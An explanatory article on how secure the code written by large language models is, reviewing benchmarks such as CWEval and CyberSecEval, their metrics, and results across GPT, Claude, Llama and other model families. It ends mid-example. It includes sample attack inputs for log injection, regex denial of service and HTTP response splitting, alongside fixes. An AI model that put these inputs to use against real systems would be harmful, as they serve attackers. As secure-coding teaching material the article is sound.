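# Security and Capability in AI Code Generation: Benchmark Evidence on General-Purpose and Closed Models, and the Effect of Step-by-Step Prompting

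## How generated code is tested for function and for security

Developers use large language models to write code from requests in ordinary language, for anything from a single function to a whole application. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) notes that public leaderboards rank these models mainly by how often their code passes functional tests. A program can pass such tests and still let an attacker read private files, run commands on the server or falsify records. Since 2021, researchers have measured how often generated code has such flaws, and they disagree about how this relates to coding ability. Some hold that better coding models write less secure code, some that security improves but lags behind, and some that newer models get better at both. They disagree partly because they counted different things and used different methods.

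### A program that works and can be attacked

The function below records failed logins. It is shortened from an example in the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) guide to secure coding in Python.

```python
import logging

def log_failed_login(user):
    logging.warning("Failed login for '%s'", user)
```

Call it with the name `guest` and the log gains one correct line. A programmer could try a hundred ordinary names and find nothing wrong. But the name comes from whoever is trying to log in, and that person can send a name with a line break inside it (Python writes the line break as `\n`):

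```
guest'\nWARNING:root:Failed login for 'administrator
```

The log then gains two lines:

```
WARNING:root:Failed login for 'guest'
WARNING:root:Failed login for 'administrator'
```

Nobody tried to log in as administrator. The words `WARNING:root:` are the prefix that Python's logging module puts before a warning by default, so the forged line looks exactly like a true one. With the same trick an attacker can make failed attempts look successful, or frame someone else. The repair is short:

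```python
import logging
import re

ALLOWED = re.compile(r"[A-Za-z0-9._-]{1,64}")

def log_failed_login(user):
    if ALLOWED.fullmatch(user):
        logging.warning("Failed login for '%s'", user)
    else:
        logging.warning("Rejected user name %r", user)
```

The program logs names made of plain letters, digits and a few marks as before. It logs any other name with `%r`, which prints a line break as the two visible characters `\n`, so the entry stays on one line. This repair changes the program's behavior. A test that logs `anna@example.org` and expects the ordinary message would now fail, because @ is not on the list of allowed characters.

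### CWE numbers, and three ways to check a program

Log injection is number 117 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software weakness maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. The entry, MITRE's *CWE-117*, describes the weakness, the harm it can cause, and how to prevent and find it, with a sample of bad code. A CWE number identifies a type of mistake, not a flaw in a particular product. Several others come up often in research on generated code: SQL injection (CWE-89), where user input becomes part of a database command; cross-site scripting (CWE-79), where it becomes part of a web page; path traversal (CWE-22), where a crafted file name leads outside the permitted folder; and HTTP response splitting (CWE-113), where inserted line breaks, as in log injection, alter the headers of a web response.

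The catalogue is a hierarchy, with broad weaknesses above narrow ones, and one mistake can fit several entries. Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, give the example of a shopping-list program in C that asks the user for the number of items and reserves memory for that many without checking the number. That omission fits CWE-20, CWE-1284, CWE-789 and CWE-400.

Researchers use functional tests to check whether a program does its job. They run it on chosen inputs and compare the results with what the task requires. A test of the logging function, for example, might log `guest` and look for the expected line. Most papers call a program that passes its tests "correct". Santos de Moura and colleagues prefer "functionally plausible", since a program can pass every test written for it and still be wrong.

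Static analysis looks for weaknesses without running the code. A tool reads the source code, works out how data moves through it, and searches for paths from a "source", where outside input enters, to a "sink", where that input can do damage. In the logging function, the source is the parameter `user` and the sink is the call to `logging.warning`. A tool finds only what it has a rule for. According to OpenSSF's list, CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, has a rule for log injection, but version 1.7.5 of Bandit, a scanner for Python, does not, so it would miss the flaw in the first function. Static tools can miss many weaknesses. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite SecurityEval, an early benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models), whose makers found the targeted weakness in 18% of Copilot's samples with CodeQL and in 74% when they read the code themselves. Static tools also flag code that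 no attacker could exploit.

A security test runs the program on an attack input and checks what happens. Here it would send the name with the line break and count the new lines in the log. The program passes if there is one new line and fails if there are two. A fail is strong evidence because the attack worked, while a pass covers only the attack that was tested. *False Security Confidence in Benign LLM Code Generation* (Ren, 2026) singles out programs that work and raise no warning from static tools but can still be successfully attacked. A programmer who sees only the passing functional test and the clean scan has no reason to look further.

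### Early results on Copilot and ChatGPT

GitHub released Copilot, an assistant that completes code as the programmer types, in June 2021. By August, Pearce and colleagues had tested it on 89 scenarios, each an unfinished program whose obvious completion could introduce a particular CWE. They requested up to 25 completions per scenario and discarded those that would not compile, which left 1,689 programs. They then checked each program only for the weakness its scenario targeted, using CodeQL where possible and checking by hand otherwise. About 40% were vulnerable. In the 54 scenarios they drew from MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses, the share was 44%, with C at 50% and Python at 38%.

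Pearce and colleagues chose situations where a mistake was likely, so the 40% does not describe Copilot's everyday output, though people often quote it as if it did. They also did not test function. If the comment asked for code to delete a database record and Copilot wrote code to update one, the program was still classed as vulnerable or safe. The 40% is therefore a share of all programs that compiled, and nobody knows how many of those did what the comment asked. But the judging was lenient toward Copilot, since a completion that built a dangerous database query but broke off before sending it counted as safe.

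One side experiment suggests how much a prompt can matter. It used a single scenario open to SQL injection and varied the surrounding file. When the file included another database function that was written safely, Copilot made no vulnerable suggestions. When that extra function was vulnerable, only one of Copilot's suggestions was safe.

Khoury, Avila and colleagues (2023), in *How Secure is Code Generated by ChatGPT?*, ran a much smaller study on the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. They requested 21 short programs in five languages, each at risk of a particular kind of attack, and did not ask for secure code. Five of the 21 were secure at first. For the other 16, they posed as a novice who had noticed something odd. They showed ChatGPT an input that broke the program and asked why, or asked directly about the weakness, and then requested a safer version. ChatGPT repaired seven of the 16, though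 the study checked only whether the intended weakness was gone. One program that had stored passwords unprotected was counted as corrected after ChatGPT added proper password hashing, but it apparently remained open to SQL injection.

ChatGPT could often explain the flaw in code it had just written. That made the result puzzling, and much of the later work on prompting starts from it. Other counts from the period were similar. *No Need to Lift a Finger Anymore?* (2023), which reused some of the Copilot scenarios, found that 994 of 2,983 valid ChatGPT snippets (33%) were vulnerable. None of these figures can settle how security relates to coding ability, because none separates the insecure programs that worked from those that did not.

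### CWEval: two tests for every task

*CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built to make that separation. It has 119 tasks covering 31 CWEs in five programming languages: 25 in Python, 23 in JavaScript, 21 in C++, 20 in C and 19 in Go, plus 11 more in C that deal only with memory errors.

Each task is based on a risky situation described in the documentation of the CWE list or of CodeQL. The model is given the first line of a function with its name and parameters, a description of what the function should do, and the libraries it may use, and it has to write the body. The description involves an operation where security matters, such as writing a message to a log or unpacking an archive, but the standard prompt never mentions security. It therefore tests whether the model writes safe code without being asked, much as it would have to for a programmer who hadn't thought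 of the danger. A second version of the prompts does ask for secure code.

The researchers then wrote two working solutions for each task, one insecure and one secure. These prove that code can do the task and still be insecure, and that a secure solution exists. Each task also has a functional test and a security test, both of which run the code. The insecure solution must pass the functional test and fail the security test, while the secure solution must pass both.

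Each generated program runs in an isolated container and gets separate pass-or-fail results for function and security. Of the four possible outcomes, the one of interest is a program that passes the functional test and fails the security test. Recording both results also matters because a function that does nothing is perfectly secure and would get full marks on a benchmark that checks only for weaknesses.

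CWEval is now commonly used to compare model versions, and its limits carry over into the studies that use it. It has 119 tasks for 31 weaknesses, but many tasks test the same weakness in different languages, so some CWEs have only one or two tasks. Each security test checks for one weakness, so an answer marked "secure" may have others. The prompts can also encourage insecure code. In the Python task on loading untrusted data, the prompt imports an unsafe loader from a library for the YAML data format, and Santos de Moura and colleagues found that most of the samples they inspected used it. Those samples were all insecure, while the one in five that called the library's safe function instead were all secure. The tasks have been public since January 2025, so newer models may have been trained on them. Each task also covers only a single function, with no surrounding application.

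### The four measures

A model can produce different programs from the same prompt, so researchers draw *n* samples for each task. Santos de Moura and colleagues drew 100, and Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues drew 10 in *Smarter, but Not Safer*. Let *T* be the number of tasks. For task *i*, let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the number of samples that pass the functional test and *b<sub>i</sub>* the number that pass both the functional and security tests.

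The first measure, func@k, is the estimated chance that at least one of *k* generated programs works, averaged over the tasks:

$$\text{func@}k=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-p_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The denominator is the number of ways to pick *k* samples out of *n*. The numerator is the number of ways to pick *k* samples that all fail, which is zero when there are fewer than *k* failures. The fraction is therefore the chance that all *k* samples fail, and one minus the fraction is the chance that at least one succeeds. The method comes from pass@k, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021 to score code on functional tests alone.

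The second measure, func-sec@k, is the same chance for a program that both works and is secure:

$$\text{func-sec@}k=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-b_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

Peng and colleagues defined these two. Cannavale and colleagues added the functionality-security gap, which is the first minus the second:

$$\Delta_{\text{sec}}(k)=\text{func@}k-\text{func-sec@}k$$

They also added the conditional vulnerability rate (CVR), the share of working programs that fail the security test. It does not depend on *k*. The sums run over whatever group of tasks is under study, for instance all tasks for one CWE:

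$$\text{CVR}=\frac{\sum_i p_i-\sum_i b_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

In an example task with 10 samples, five work and are secure, three work but can be attacked, and two are broken. At *k* = 1, the formulas reduce to plain shares, so func@1 is 8/10 = 0.80 and func-sec@1 is 5/10 = 0.50. At *k* = 3, there are 120 ways to choose three samples from the ten. Every choice includes at least one working sample because only two are broken, so func@3 is 1. Ten of the 120 choices contain no sample that is both working and secure, so func-sec@3 is 1 − 10/120, or about 0.92.

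| Measure | *k* = 1 | *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| func@k | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| func-sec@k | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Functionality-security gap | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Conditional vulnerability rate | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The gap has shrunk from 30 points to 8, although the ten programs are the same. At *k* = 1 the gap is the share of all samples that work but are insecure. At larger *k* it is the share of tasks, on average, where the *k* attempts include a working program but none that is also secure. A high func-sec@50 therefore means that fifty attempts usually include a secure answer, which is useful for judging a model's abilities but of little use to someone who accepts the first answer. Three attempts also don't help a programmer who can check only function, because a random pick among the attempts that work is still insecure 3 times in 8.

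At *k* = 1, when every task has the same number of samples, the gap equals func@1 multiplied by the conditional vulnerability rate over the same tasks. In the example, this is 0.80 × 0.375 = 0.30. A model's gap can therefore narrow because the model gets worse at coding. If only 4 samples in 10 worked and 37.5% of the working programs were still insecure, the gap would fall to 0.15 even though the working code was no more secure.

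The conditional rate avoids that problem, but it ignores how many programs work. A model that produces one working program in a hundred attempts scores zero, the best possible rate, if that program is secure. If no program works, the rate is undefined. Ren, who defines the same ratio under the name "false security confidence rate", recommends always reporting it with the share of programs that work. Each measure leaves something out, and two measures can rank the same models differently.

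### Kinds of model and kinds of reasoning

The developer of a closed model offers it only as a service and does not publish its weights, the numbers learned during training. OpenAI's GPT series, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are closed. Anyone with enough hardware can download and run an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen or DeepSeek's models.

Researchers who study a closed model depend on what its maker still serves and which settings it allows. Santos de Moura and colleagues reused Peng and colleagues' earlier results for Gemini 1.5 Pro because Google has withdrawn the model. They sampled every model at a temperature of 0.8 (a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each next word) except GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, which accept only 1. They ran the open-weight models on their own cluster, mostly in compressed versions that the makers publish to save memory.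 Earlier studies suggest that such compression does little harm to functional scores, but this is not direct evidence about security.

Both closed and open models can be specialised for code. Codex, the model behind the first Copilot, was GPT-3 with further training on code from GitHub, and Qwen 3 Coder is a more recent specialist with open weights. Most models in current comparisons, whether closed or open, are general-purpose models that also write code. Santos de Moura and colleagues, for example, tested 32 models, of which three were code specialists.

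In this literature, "reasoning" can mean either chain-of-thought prompting or built-in reasoning. Chain-of-thought prompting means instructing the model in the prompt to work step by step before answering, for example by listing a task's risks before writing the function. It does not change the model itself. Built-in reasoning comes from training. The model produces working before its answer without being instructed to, and the user can often set how much through an effort level or a limit on tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A user can also combine the two by giving a step-by-step prompt to a model with built-in reasoning.

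An experiment can use the same model throughout and change only the prompt to test chain-of-thought prompting, or only the effort setting to test built-in reasoning. A comparison between a model that reasons and another that does not also reflects any other differences in their training. Cannavale and colleagues set the effort of GPT-5.2 to "none" so that it would answer directly, as the older GPT models in their series do. Santos de Moura and colleagues let reasoning models reason. Because such a model can use up CWEval's limit of 2,048 tokens per answer before it writes any code, they had to raise the limit to 65,536 for most models. In their data, GPT-4o answers directly and GPT-5 reasons first, so a difference in security between them could come from the reasoning, the rest of the training, or both.

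## The view that better coding models write less secure code

A language model learns to write code by predicting code that people have written, and much of that code is insecure. A model that predicts this code more accurately may also reproduce its flaws more accurately than a weaker model would. More capable models also write more elaborate programs, and each extra feature or optimisation can introduce a mistake that a simpler program would not contain. Both arguments are compatible with ChatGPT's ability to explain flaws in its own code.

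People also write careful code, though, and a better imitator should continue that more faithfully too. In Pearce and colleagues' side experiment, Copilot largely followed the habits already in the file. So if models imitate, better ones should match their context more closely, and test results will depend on the context the testers choose.

### CyberSecEval

The view goes back to *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that Meta published in December 2023. It uses a detector with 189 static rules that cover 50 CWEs in eight programming languages. Bhatt and colleagues ran the detector over a large body of open-source code and collected the insecure practices it found. One example is a call to `strcpy`, a C function that copies text without checking whether it fits in the destination.

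They turned these places into two kinds of test. In an autocomplete test, the model receives the ten lines before the insecure practice and continues from there. In an instruction test, the model receives a request for similar code, written by another language model based on the original. An answer passes if the same detector finds nothing in it, and no one runs the code.

Bhatt and colleagues tested seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama (Llama 2 with further training on code) and OpenAI GPT families. Their detector flagged an insecure practice in 30% of the answers on average. To check the detector, they labelled 50 answers per language by hand. They found that 96% of the answers it had flagged were insecure, and that it had caught 79% of the insecure ones.

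They also gave each answer a quality score, and models with higher scores generally did worse on security in both kinds of test. The models also tended to do worse on security in the languages they wrote best. Bhatt and colleagues speculated that the argument from imitation might explain this, because a model that is better at learning patterns from its training data would be more likely to pick up the insecure ones.

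### What the quality score rewards

The quality score was BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts how many short runs of words two texts share. Here it compared the model's answer with the original open-source code. In its standard form,

$$\text{BLEU}=B\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

where *p<sub>n</sub>* is the share of the answer's runs of *n* tokens that also occur in the original, and *B* lowers the score of answers shorter than the original.

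But the original code was in the test because it contained an insecure practice. Suppose the line to predict is `strcpy(dest, name);`, where `dest` is a fixed-size array, and count each name and punctuation mark as one token. Three possible answers would score as follows:

| Answer | BLEU | Security test |
|---|---|---|
| `strcpy(dest, name);` | 1.00 | Fail |
| `snprintf(dest, sizeof dest, "%s", name);` | 0.30 | Pass |
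| `return 0;` | 0.00 | Pass |

The second answer does the same job safely, because `snprintf` stops at the end of the array. It shares 6 of its 12 single tokens with the original, 5 of its 11 pairs, 3 of its 10 triples and 1 of its 9 runs of four, which gives a quality score of 0.30. The flawed answer gets a perfect score. Quality and security could therefore be negatively correlated even if coding skill had no effect on security.

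This is a deduction from the method, and Bhatt and colleagues did not test for it. Real answers are several lines long, and the insecure line may be a small part of them, so the effect on actual scores could be much weaker than in the example. However, the detector adds to the effect, because Bhatt and colleagues used it both to select the original code and to judge the answers. An answer that copies the original is therefore very likely to trigger the same rule, while one that is insecure in some other way may match no rule.

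Another problem is that useless answers can pass, as the third answer in the table does. Suppose two models use a dangerous call in 40% of their serious attempts at a task. If the weaker model makes a serious attempt 50% of the time and the stronger one 90% of the time, the detector will flag 20% of the weaker model's answers and 36% of the stronger model's. The stronger model looks worse only because it attempted the task seriously more often. Bhatt and colleagues reported a quality score, BLEU, because they knew that unusable code could do well on security, but the pass rate still includes the useless answers.

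Bhatt and colleagues' figures fit this view poorly if the models are ranked by reputation instead of BLEU. Code Llama was clearly a better coder than Llama 2, and Bhatt and colleagues describe CodeLlama-34b-instruct as the most capable coding model they tested. Yet it passed 75% of the tests, so its 25% failure rate was below the 30% average.

### SALLM and CyberSecEval 3

In *SALLM*, Siddiq, Devareddy and da Silva Santos (2024) did run the code. They wrote 100 Python prompts covering 45 CWEs, each with a functional test and a security test. They drew 10 answers per prompt from five models at several temperatures and also scanned the answers with CodeQL. GPT-4 wrote the most working code at low temperatures, and StarCoder, an open-weight code model, wrote the least. Yet StarCoder had the lowest share of vulnerable answers at almost every temperature. Siddiq and colleagues concluded that developers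 choosing a model face a trade-off between function and security.

The figures below are for a single answer per prompt:

| Model and temperature | Works | Vulnerable in tests | Vulnerable by CodeQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder, 0.6 | 8.6% | 34.1% | 20.2% |
| GPT-3.5, 0.6 | 40.0% | 46.3% | 46.2% |
| GPT-4, 0.6 | 44.5% | 49.7% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4, 0.8 | 20.7% | 16.8% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4, 1.0 | 42.1% | 47.8% | 43.9% |

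StarCoder's low vulnerability rate at a temperature of 0.6 is weak evidence of how safely it codes, because fewer than one in ten of its programs worked and the vulnerability columns count all programs, working or not. At 0.8, for example, GPT-4's share of working programs fell by more than half, which Siddiq and colleagues do not explain, and the share that the tests found vulnerable fell from about 50% to 17%. CodeQL, which checks code without running it, flagged about as much as before. So GPT-4 apparently went on writing the same kind of code, but fewer of its programs ran well enough to be attacked.

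GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are a fairer comparison because their code worked about equally often. At temperature 0.6, the tests found slightly more vulnerable programs from GPT-4, and CodeQL found almost the same number from each. The set-up also differed between the closed and open-weight models. The GPT models could use 512 tokens per answer and the others 256, because GPT answers often included an explanation. StarCoder had not been trained to follow instructions. Less than 1% of GPT-4's answers compiled before Siddiq and colleagues' software removed the explanations and made other small repairs, after which 89% did.

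Siddiq and colleagues used a second security measure, the share of prompts for which every sampled answer was free of detected flaws. The five models scored similarly on it, so StarCoder's lead also depended on the choice of measure.

Meta repeated its earlier claim the following year in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), which tested the open-weight Llama 3 models and reported that larger models generate more insecure code. The smallest, with 8 billion parameters, had a lower rate of insecure code than the largest, with 405 billion. The largest did slightly worse than GPT-4 Turbo, a closed model. It gave insecure answers to 30.55% of autocomplete prompts, compared with 29.84% for GPT-4 Turbo, and to 38.57% of instruction prompts, compared with 35.24%. Wan and colleagues again used static analysis and did not count how many answers worked, so a small model could still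 score better by writing unusable code. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4 Turbo, so the model cannot be placed on a trend by size.

### Out-of-bounds reads in newer GPT and Claude models

Better evidence for the view has come from CWEval, which lets researchers count insecure programs only among those that work. In 2026, Cannavale and colleagues used it to compare successive versions of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama, and Santos de Moura and colleagues did the same for seven model families. Only GPT appeared in both studies, and in both its newest models had a smaller gap between functionality and security than its oldest. But on some types of weakness, newer models did much worse than older ones.

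The clearest case is the out-of-bounds read, in which a program reads data from before the start or after the end of the memory it is meant to use. An attacker may be able to crash the program this way or see data that belongs to another part of it. The weakness is common in human code too: GCVE's *CWE-125 Out-of-bounds Read*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists 11,292 known cases. Cannavale and colleagues measured these conditional vulnerability rates for it:

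| Family | Rate for each version, oldest to newest |
|---|---|
| GPT (4 Turbo, 4o, 4.1, 5.2) | 0.00, 0.00, 0.90, 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.7, 4, 4.5) | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Llama (3, 3.1, 3.3, 4 Scout) | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 |

They attribute the rise to the newest models attempting low-level optimisations with complicated pointer arithmetic, in which the program calculates memory addresses itself. Older models, they say, write conservative code. The two C functions below, which are not from the study, illustrate the difference. Each should return the reading at position `i`, or −1 if there is none.

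```c
int get_reading_simple(const int *readings, int count, int i) {
    if (i < 0 || i >= count)
        return -1;
    return readings[i];
}

int get_reading_pointer(const int *readings, int count, int i) {
    const int *p = readings + i;
    const int *end = readings + count;
    return p < end ? *p : -1;
}
```

With three readings, both functions return the right values for positions 0, 1 and 2, and both return −1 for position 3. A functional test would probably cover only these positions. For position −1, the first function returns −1. The second calculates an address just before the first reading, checks only that it is lower than `end`, and returns whatever the memory there contains.

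Santos de Moura and colleagues confirm the rise for OpenAI, whose newest models produce this weakness more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which both had a rate of zero. The newest OpenAI models they tested reasoned before answering, whereas Cannavale and colleagues had switched reasoning off in GPT-5.2, so built-in reasoning alone cannot be the cause. But of the seven model families, only OpenAI's ended worse than it began. In some open-weight families, the rate spiked at the middle version and then fell below its starting point. If coding ability itself caused these errors, the newest Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen models should show them too.

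The explanation also lacks sufficient support, because Cannavale and colleagues do not report a measure of code complexity. The same rates would appear if newer models wrote equally simple code but had stopped adding a check that the task description didn't ask for.

### Plain searches that became regular expressions

For CWE-400, uncontrolled resource consumption, there is firmer evidence of the mechanism. The rate rose in the flagship models of Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, and Santos de Moura and colleagues read samples of the code to find out why. The function receives a text and a search pattern from its caller. Earlier models looked for the pattern as plain text. The newest flagships treat it as a regular expression, a small language for describing patterns in text. In Python the change would look something like this:

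```python
import re

def contains_plain(text, pattern):
    return pattern in text

def contains_regex(text, pattern):
    return re.search(pattern, text) is not None
```

The second function is more powerful. Given the pattern `colou?r`, it finds both the British and the American spelling, while the first looks for a literal question mark. Both functions would pass a test with ordinary words. But an attacker could send the second function the pattern `(a+)+$` and a text of thirty *a*s followed by an exclamation mark.

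The pattern asks for one or more groups of *a* that run up to the end of the text. The text cannot match because of the exclamation mark, but Python's search finds this out only by trying the possible groupings one after another. Thirty letters have 29 gaps between them, and each gap may or may not be a boundary between two groups. For *n* letters, the number of ways to divide them is

$$2^{\,n-1}$$

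which for thirty letters is about 537 million. Each further letter doubles it, and at forty letters there are about 550 billion. One short request can keep a processor busy for hours, and a few of them can stop a server from answering anyone else. The plain search has no such problem. A programmer who really needs regular expressions can set a time limit or use a search engine that doesn't work by trial and error.

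Human programmers make the same mistake. Two search functions in NLTK, a Python library for processing language, accepted regular expressions from users without checking them or limiting the search time. An August 2026 advisory in the database of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, described the flaw, duplicating an earlier advisory.

This case fits the argument from ambition well, because the insecure version is the more general program. Santos de Moura and colleagues do not settle whether the training of newer models favours such general solutions. Cannavale and colleagues' GPT figures for CWE-1333, which covers regular expressions that can take extremely long to run, also fit the argument. The rate was zero for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, 0.64 for GPT-4.1 and 0.75 for GPT-5.2. It was zero for all the Claude and Llama models.

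### Other weaknesses, and the tasks behind the rates

Santos de Moura and colleagues found several more cases of newer models doing worse. Among the newest models, Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest rate of integer overflow (CWE-190), where a calculation exceeds the largest number a variable can hold, though Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost none. Eval injection (CWE-95), in which a program runs user input as code, also reappeared in Gemini 3.1 Pro's code. DeepSeek's newest models load untrusted data unsafely (CWE-502) in almost every working program. GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's newest compact model, is less secure than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weaknesses the researchers examined closely.

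Qwen 3 Coder, like Code Llama, is a code specialist. Its larger version is clearly the least secure of the three Qwen flagships on six of the 16 weaknesses, and Qwen 3.5, the general-purpose model that followed, recovered on all six. This could mean that specialising in code harms security. But Qwen 3 Coder is also the only one of the three that answers without reasoning first, so the lack of reasoning could be responsible instead, or both could contribute.

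All these rates are based on few tasks. Santos de Moura and colleagues don't report how many tasks cover each weakness, but their description of CWEval limits the possible number. Fifteen of the 31 CWEs have tasks in all five languages, which accounts for at least 75 of the 119 tasks. So the other 16 CWEs share at most 44 tasks, fewer than three each on average. Out-of-bounds reads must be in this second group, because Python raises an error instead of reading past the end of a list. For CWE-400, Santos de Moura and colleagues refer to "the task" in the singular, so its rate seems to come from one scenario, perhaps repeated in several languages.

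If only one task tests for out-of-bounds reads, the jump from 0.00 to 1.00 that Cannavale and colleagues report compares at most ten programs from one model with ten from another. Santos de Moura and colleagues' larger samples show much more precisely how a model handles that task, but they don't show any better how it handles others. With so few tasks, one change in a model's usual solution can move a rate from one extreme to the other. The rate for integer overflow was 0.00 for GPT-4 Turbo, 1.00 for GPT-4o and 0.00 again for GPT-4.1.

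The rises also look less striking next to the falls. Cannavale and colleagues chart 12 weaknesses for each model, and between the first and last versions of each family these changed substantially:

| Family | Rose | Fell |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | Out-of-bounds read (CWE-125), slow regular expressions (CWE-1333), unsafe loading of data (CWE-502) | Path traversal (CWE-22), cross-site scripting (CWE-79), server-side request forgery (CWE-918) |
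| Claude Sonnet | Out-of-bounds read (CWE-125) | Path traversal (CWE-22), cross-site scripting (CWE-79) |
| Llama | Buffer overflow (CWE-120) | Eval injection (CWE-95) |

In the GPT family, three weaknesses became more common, three became less common, and six stayed about the same. If more capable models generally wrote less secure code, the increases should clearly outnumber the decreases. The evidence supports the narrower claim that a new version can make serious mistakes its predecessor did not make. With regular expressions, it makes them because it attempts a more general solution.

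## The view that security lags behind working code

If newer models improve on some weaknesses and get worse on others, better coding ability may not make their code either more or less secure. On this second view, models write working code because their developers train and select them for it, and secure code only as far as someone also trains them to. Cannavale and colleagues, who hold this view, call security "a distinct objective requiring explicit alignment mechanisms". They note that OpenAI presented GPT-5.2's coding ability mainly through functional benchmarks, and that Meta's documentation for Llama 4 includes no systematic test of the security of the model's code. Meta is an awkward example, though, because it built CyberSecEval and had used it on Llama 3.

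### Three model families on CWEval

Cannavale and colleagues tested four successive versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama. They drew 10 programs per model for each of CWEval's 119 tasks, 14,280 in all, and reported their main results at *k* = 10. With ten samples, func@10 is simply the share of tasks on which at least one of the ten programs worked. The percentages for the newest models therefore convert back into whole tasks:

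| Newest model | Tasks with a working program | Tasks with a working and secure program | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 109 | 97 | 12 (10%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 110 | 89 | 21 (17.7%) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 106 | 76 | 30 (25.2%) |

The three models differ by at most four in the number of tasks they can complete, and by as many as 21 in the number they can complete securely. A buyer who compared only their functional scores would miss the second difference. Functional scores were also no longer improving much. Cannavale and colleagues describe func@10 as level at above 90% in all three families, which is nearly right, though Llama 3 started at 86.5% and Llama 4 Scout's figures work out to 89%.

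These gaps, like any measured over several attempts, make the models look more secure than they are, because one secure program in ten is enough to remove a task from the gap.

### How much the closed models improved

To measure change over time, Cannavale and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each family:

$$\text{gap}_{v,t}=\alpha+\beta_v+u_t+\varepsilon_{v,t}$$

Here α is the average gap of the oldest version, β<sub>v</sub> is how much the gap of version *v* differs from it, *u<sub>t</sub>* allows for some tasks being riskier than others, and ε is the remaining noise. A negative β<sub>v</sub> means that version *v* has a narrower gap than the oldest version.

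| Family | Second version | Third version | Fourth version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (from 4 Turbo) | −0.047 | −0.144 | −0.216 |
| Claude Sonnet (from 3.5) | −0.044 | −0.059 | −0.129 |
| Llama (from 3) | −0.021 | +0.037 | −0.019 |

All the GPT and Claude changes are statistically significant, and none of the Llama changes are. Cannavale and colleagues summarize the closed models' improvement as "practically marginal", at about −0.05. That figure fits GPT-4o and the two middle Claude versions, but GPT-5.2's change is more than four times as large and Claude Sonnet 4.5's is more than twice as large. The figure makes more sense as an average per release, which is −0.07 for GPT and −0.04 for Claude. But a developer who moved from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.2 got the combined effect of three releases, a drop of 21.6 points, which is not marginal.

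The 21.6 points and GPT-5.2's final gap of 10 are probably on different scales, so their sum may not be the family's starting gap. At *k* = 10, the gap can change only by whole tasks, but 21.6% of 119 tasks is 25.7. The coefficients therefore seem to describe single attempts, which is closer to what a programmer who accepts the first answer would experience.

In the two closed families, security improved faster than function. The table shows a negative β for both, which by Cannavale and colleagues' own rule means that function grew more slowly, even though they write that security "evolves more slowly." Security was still behind because it had started far lower. Part of the difference in growth comes from the ceiling on function, since a model that already solves nine tasks in ten has little left to gain.

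The results can't show why the closed models improved, because two explanations would produce the same curve. OpenAI and Anthropic may have trained the models specifically to write secure code, as this view would require, or the models' code may have become more secure as their general ability improved.

#### GPT-5.2 without reasoning

Cannavale and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 with its reasoning switched off, which makes its improvement more impressive. But many people use the model with reasoning on, and the final gap of 10% might be smaller or larger for them, which the experiment did not test. The results are good evidence that GPT models improved between 2024 and the end of 2025, but weaker evidence of how far the best available GPT set-up still lagged.

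#### The end of the Llama line

The first three Llama models all have 70 billion parameters. The fourth, Llama 4 Scout, has a different design that uses only 17 billion of its 109 billion parameters at a time. Cannavale and colleagues chose it because their hardware could not run the largest Llama 4 model and the mid-sized one was unavailable. Scout's result therefore reflects its different size and design as well as its newer generation, and these differences could have hidden a real improvement in Meta's training.

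Without Scout, the Llama models in the comparison date only from April to December 2024. Over almost the same months, from GPT-4 Turbo to the November version of GPT-4o, GPT's gap narrowed by less than five points. Its large gains came with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2, both released in 2025, and Scout is the only Llama model in the comparison from that year. The difference between the improving closed models and the stagnant open one is therefore partly a difference between 2025 and 2024 releases. It also depends on a single open-weight family, and Santos de Moura and colleagues found that the other five open-weight families they tested all narrowed their gaps.

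### Line breaks in logs and headers

Two weaknesses persisted across nearly all models. In Cannavale and colleagues' tests of 12 models, every working program was insecure against log injection (CWE-117). For HTTP response splitting (CWE-113), the proportion of working programs that were insecure was 1.00 for 11 models and 0.98 for GPT-5.2. Santos de Moura and colleagues found nearly the same across their 32 models. The only substantial exception was GPT-5, which secured more than half of its working programs against response splitting, but OpenAI's next flagship model lost part of that gain.

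The typical log failure is a line such as `logger.info("User:" + username)`, which passes the user's text straight to the log. The failures on response splitting are more curious, because the code often does check its input. A web server's reply starts with headers, one per line, which tell the browser how to treat the page. The Python function below, written for illustration, adds one:

```python
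ALLOWED = {"X-Request-Id", "X-Label"}

def add_header(headers, name, value):
    if name not in ALLOWED:
        raise ValueError("header not allowed")
    value.encode("utf-8")  # raises an error if the text is not valid
    headers.append(f"{name}: {value}\r\n")
```

It allows only two header names and makes sure that the value is valid text. But `\r\n`, the pair of characters that ends a header line, is perfectly valid text. Suppose an attacker gets a visitor to open a link that supplies the value `42\r\nSet-Cookie: session=abc`. The server then sends two headers instead of one:

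```
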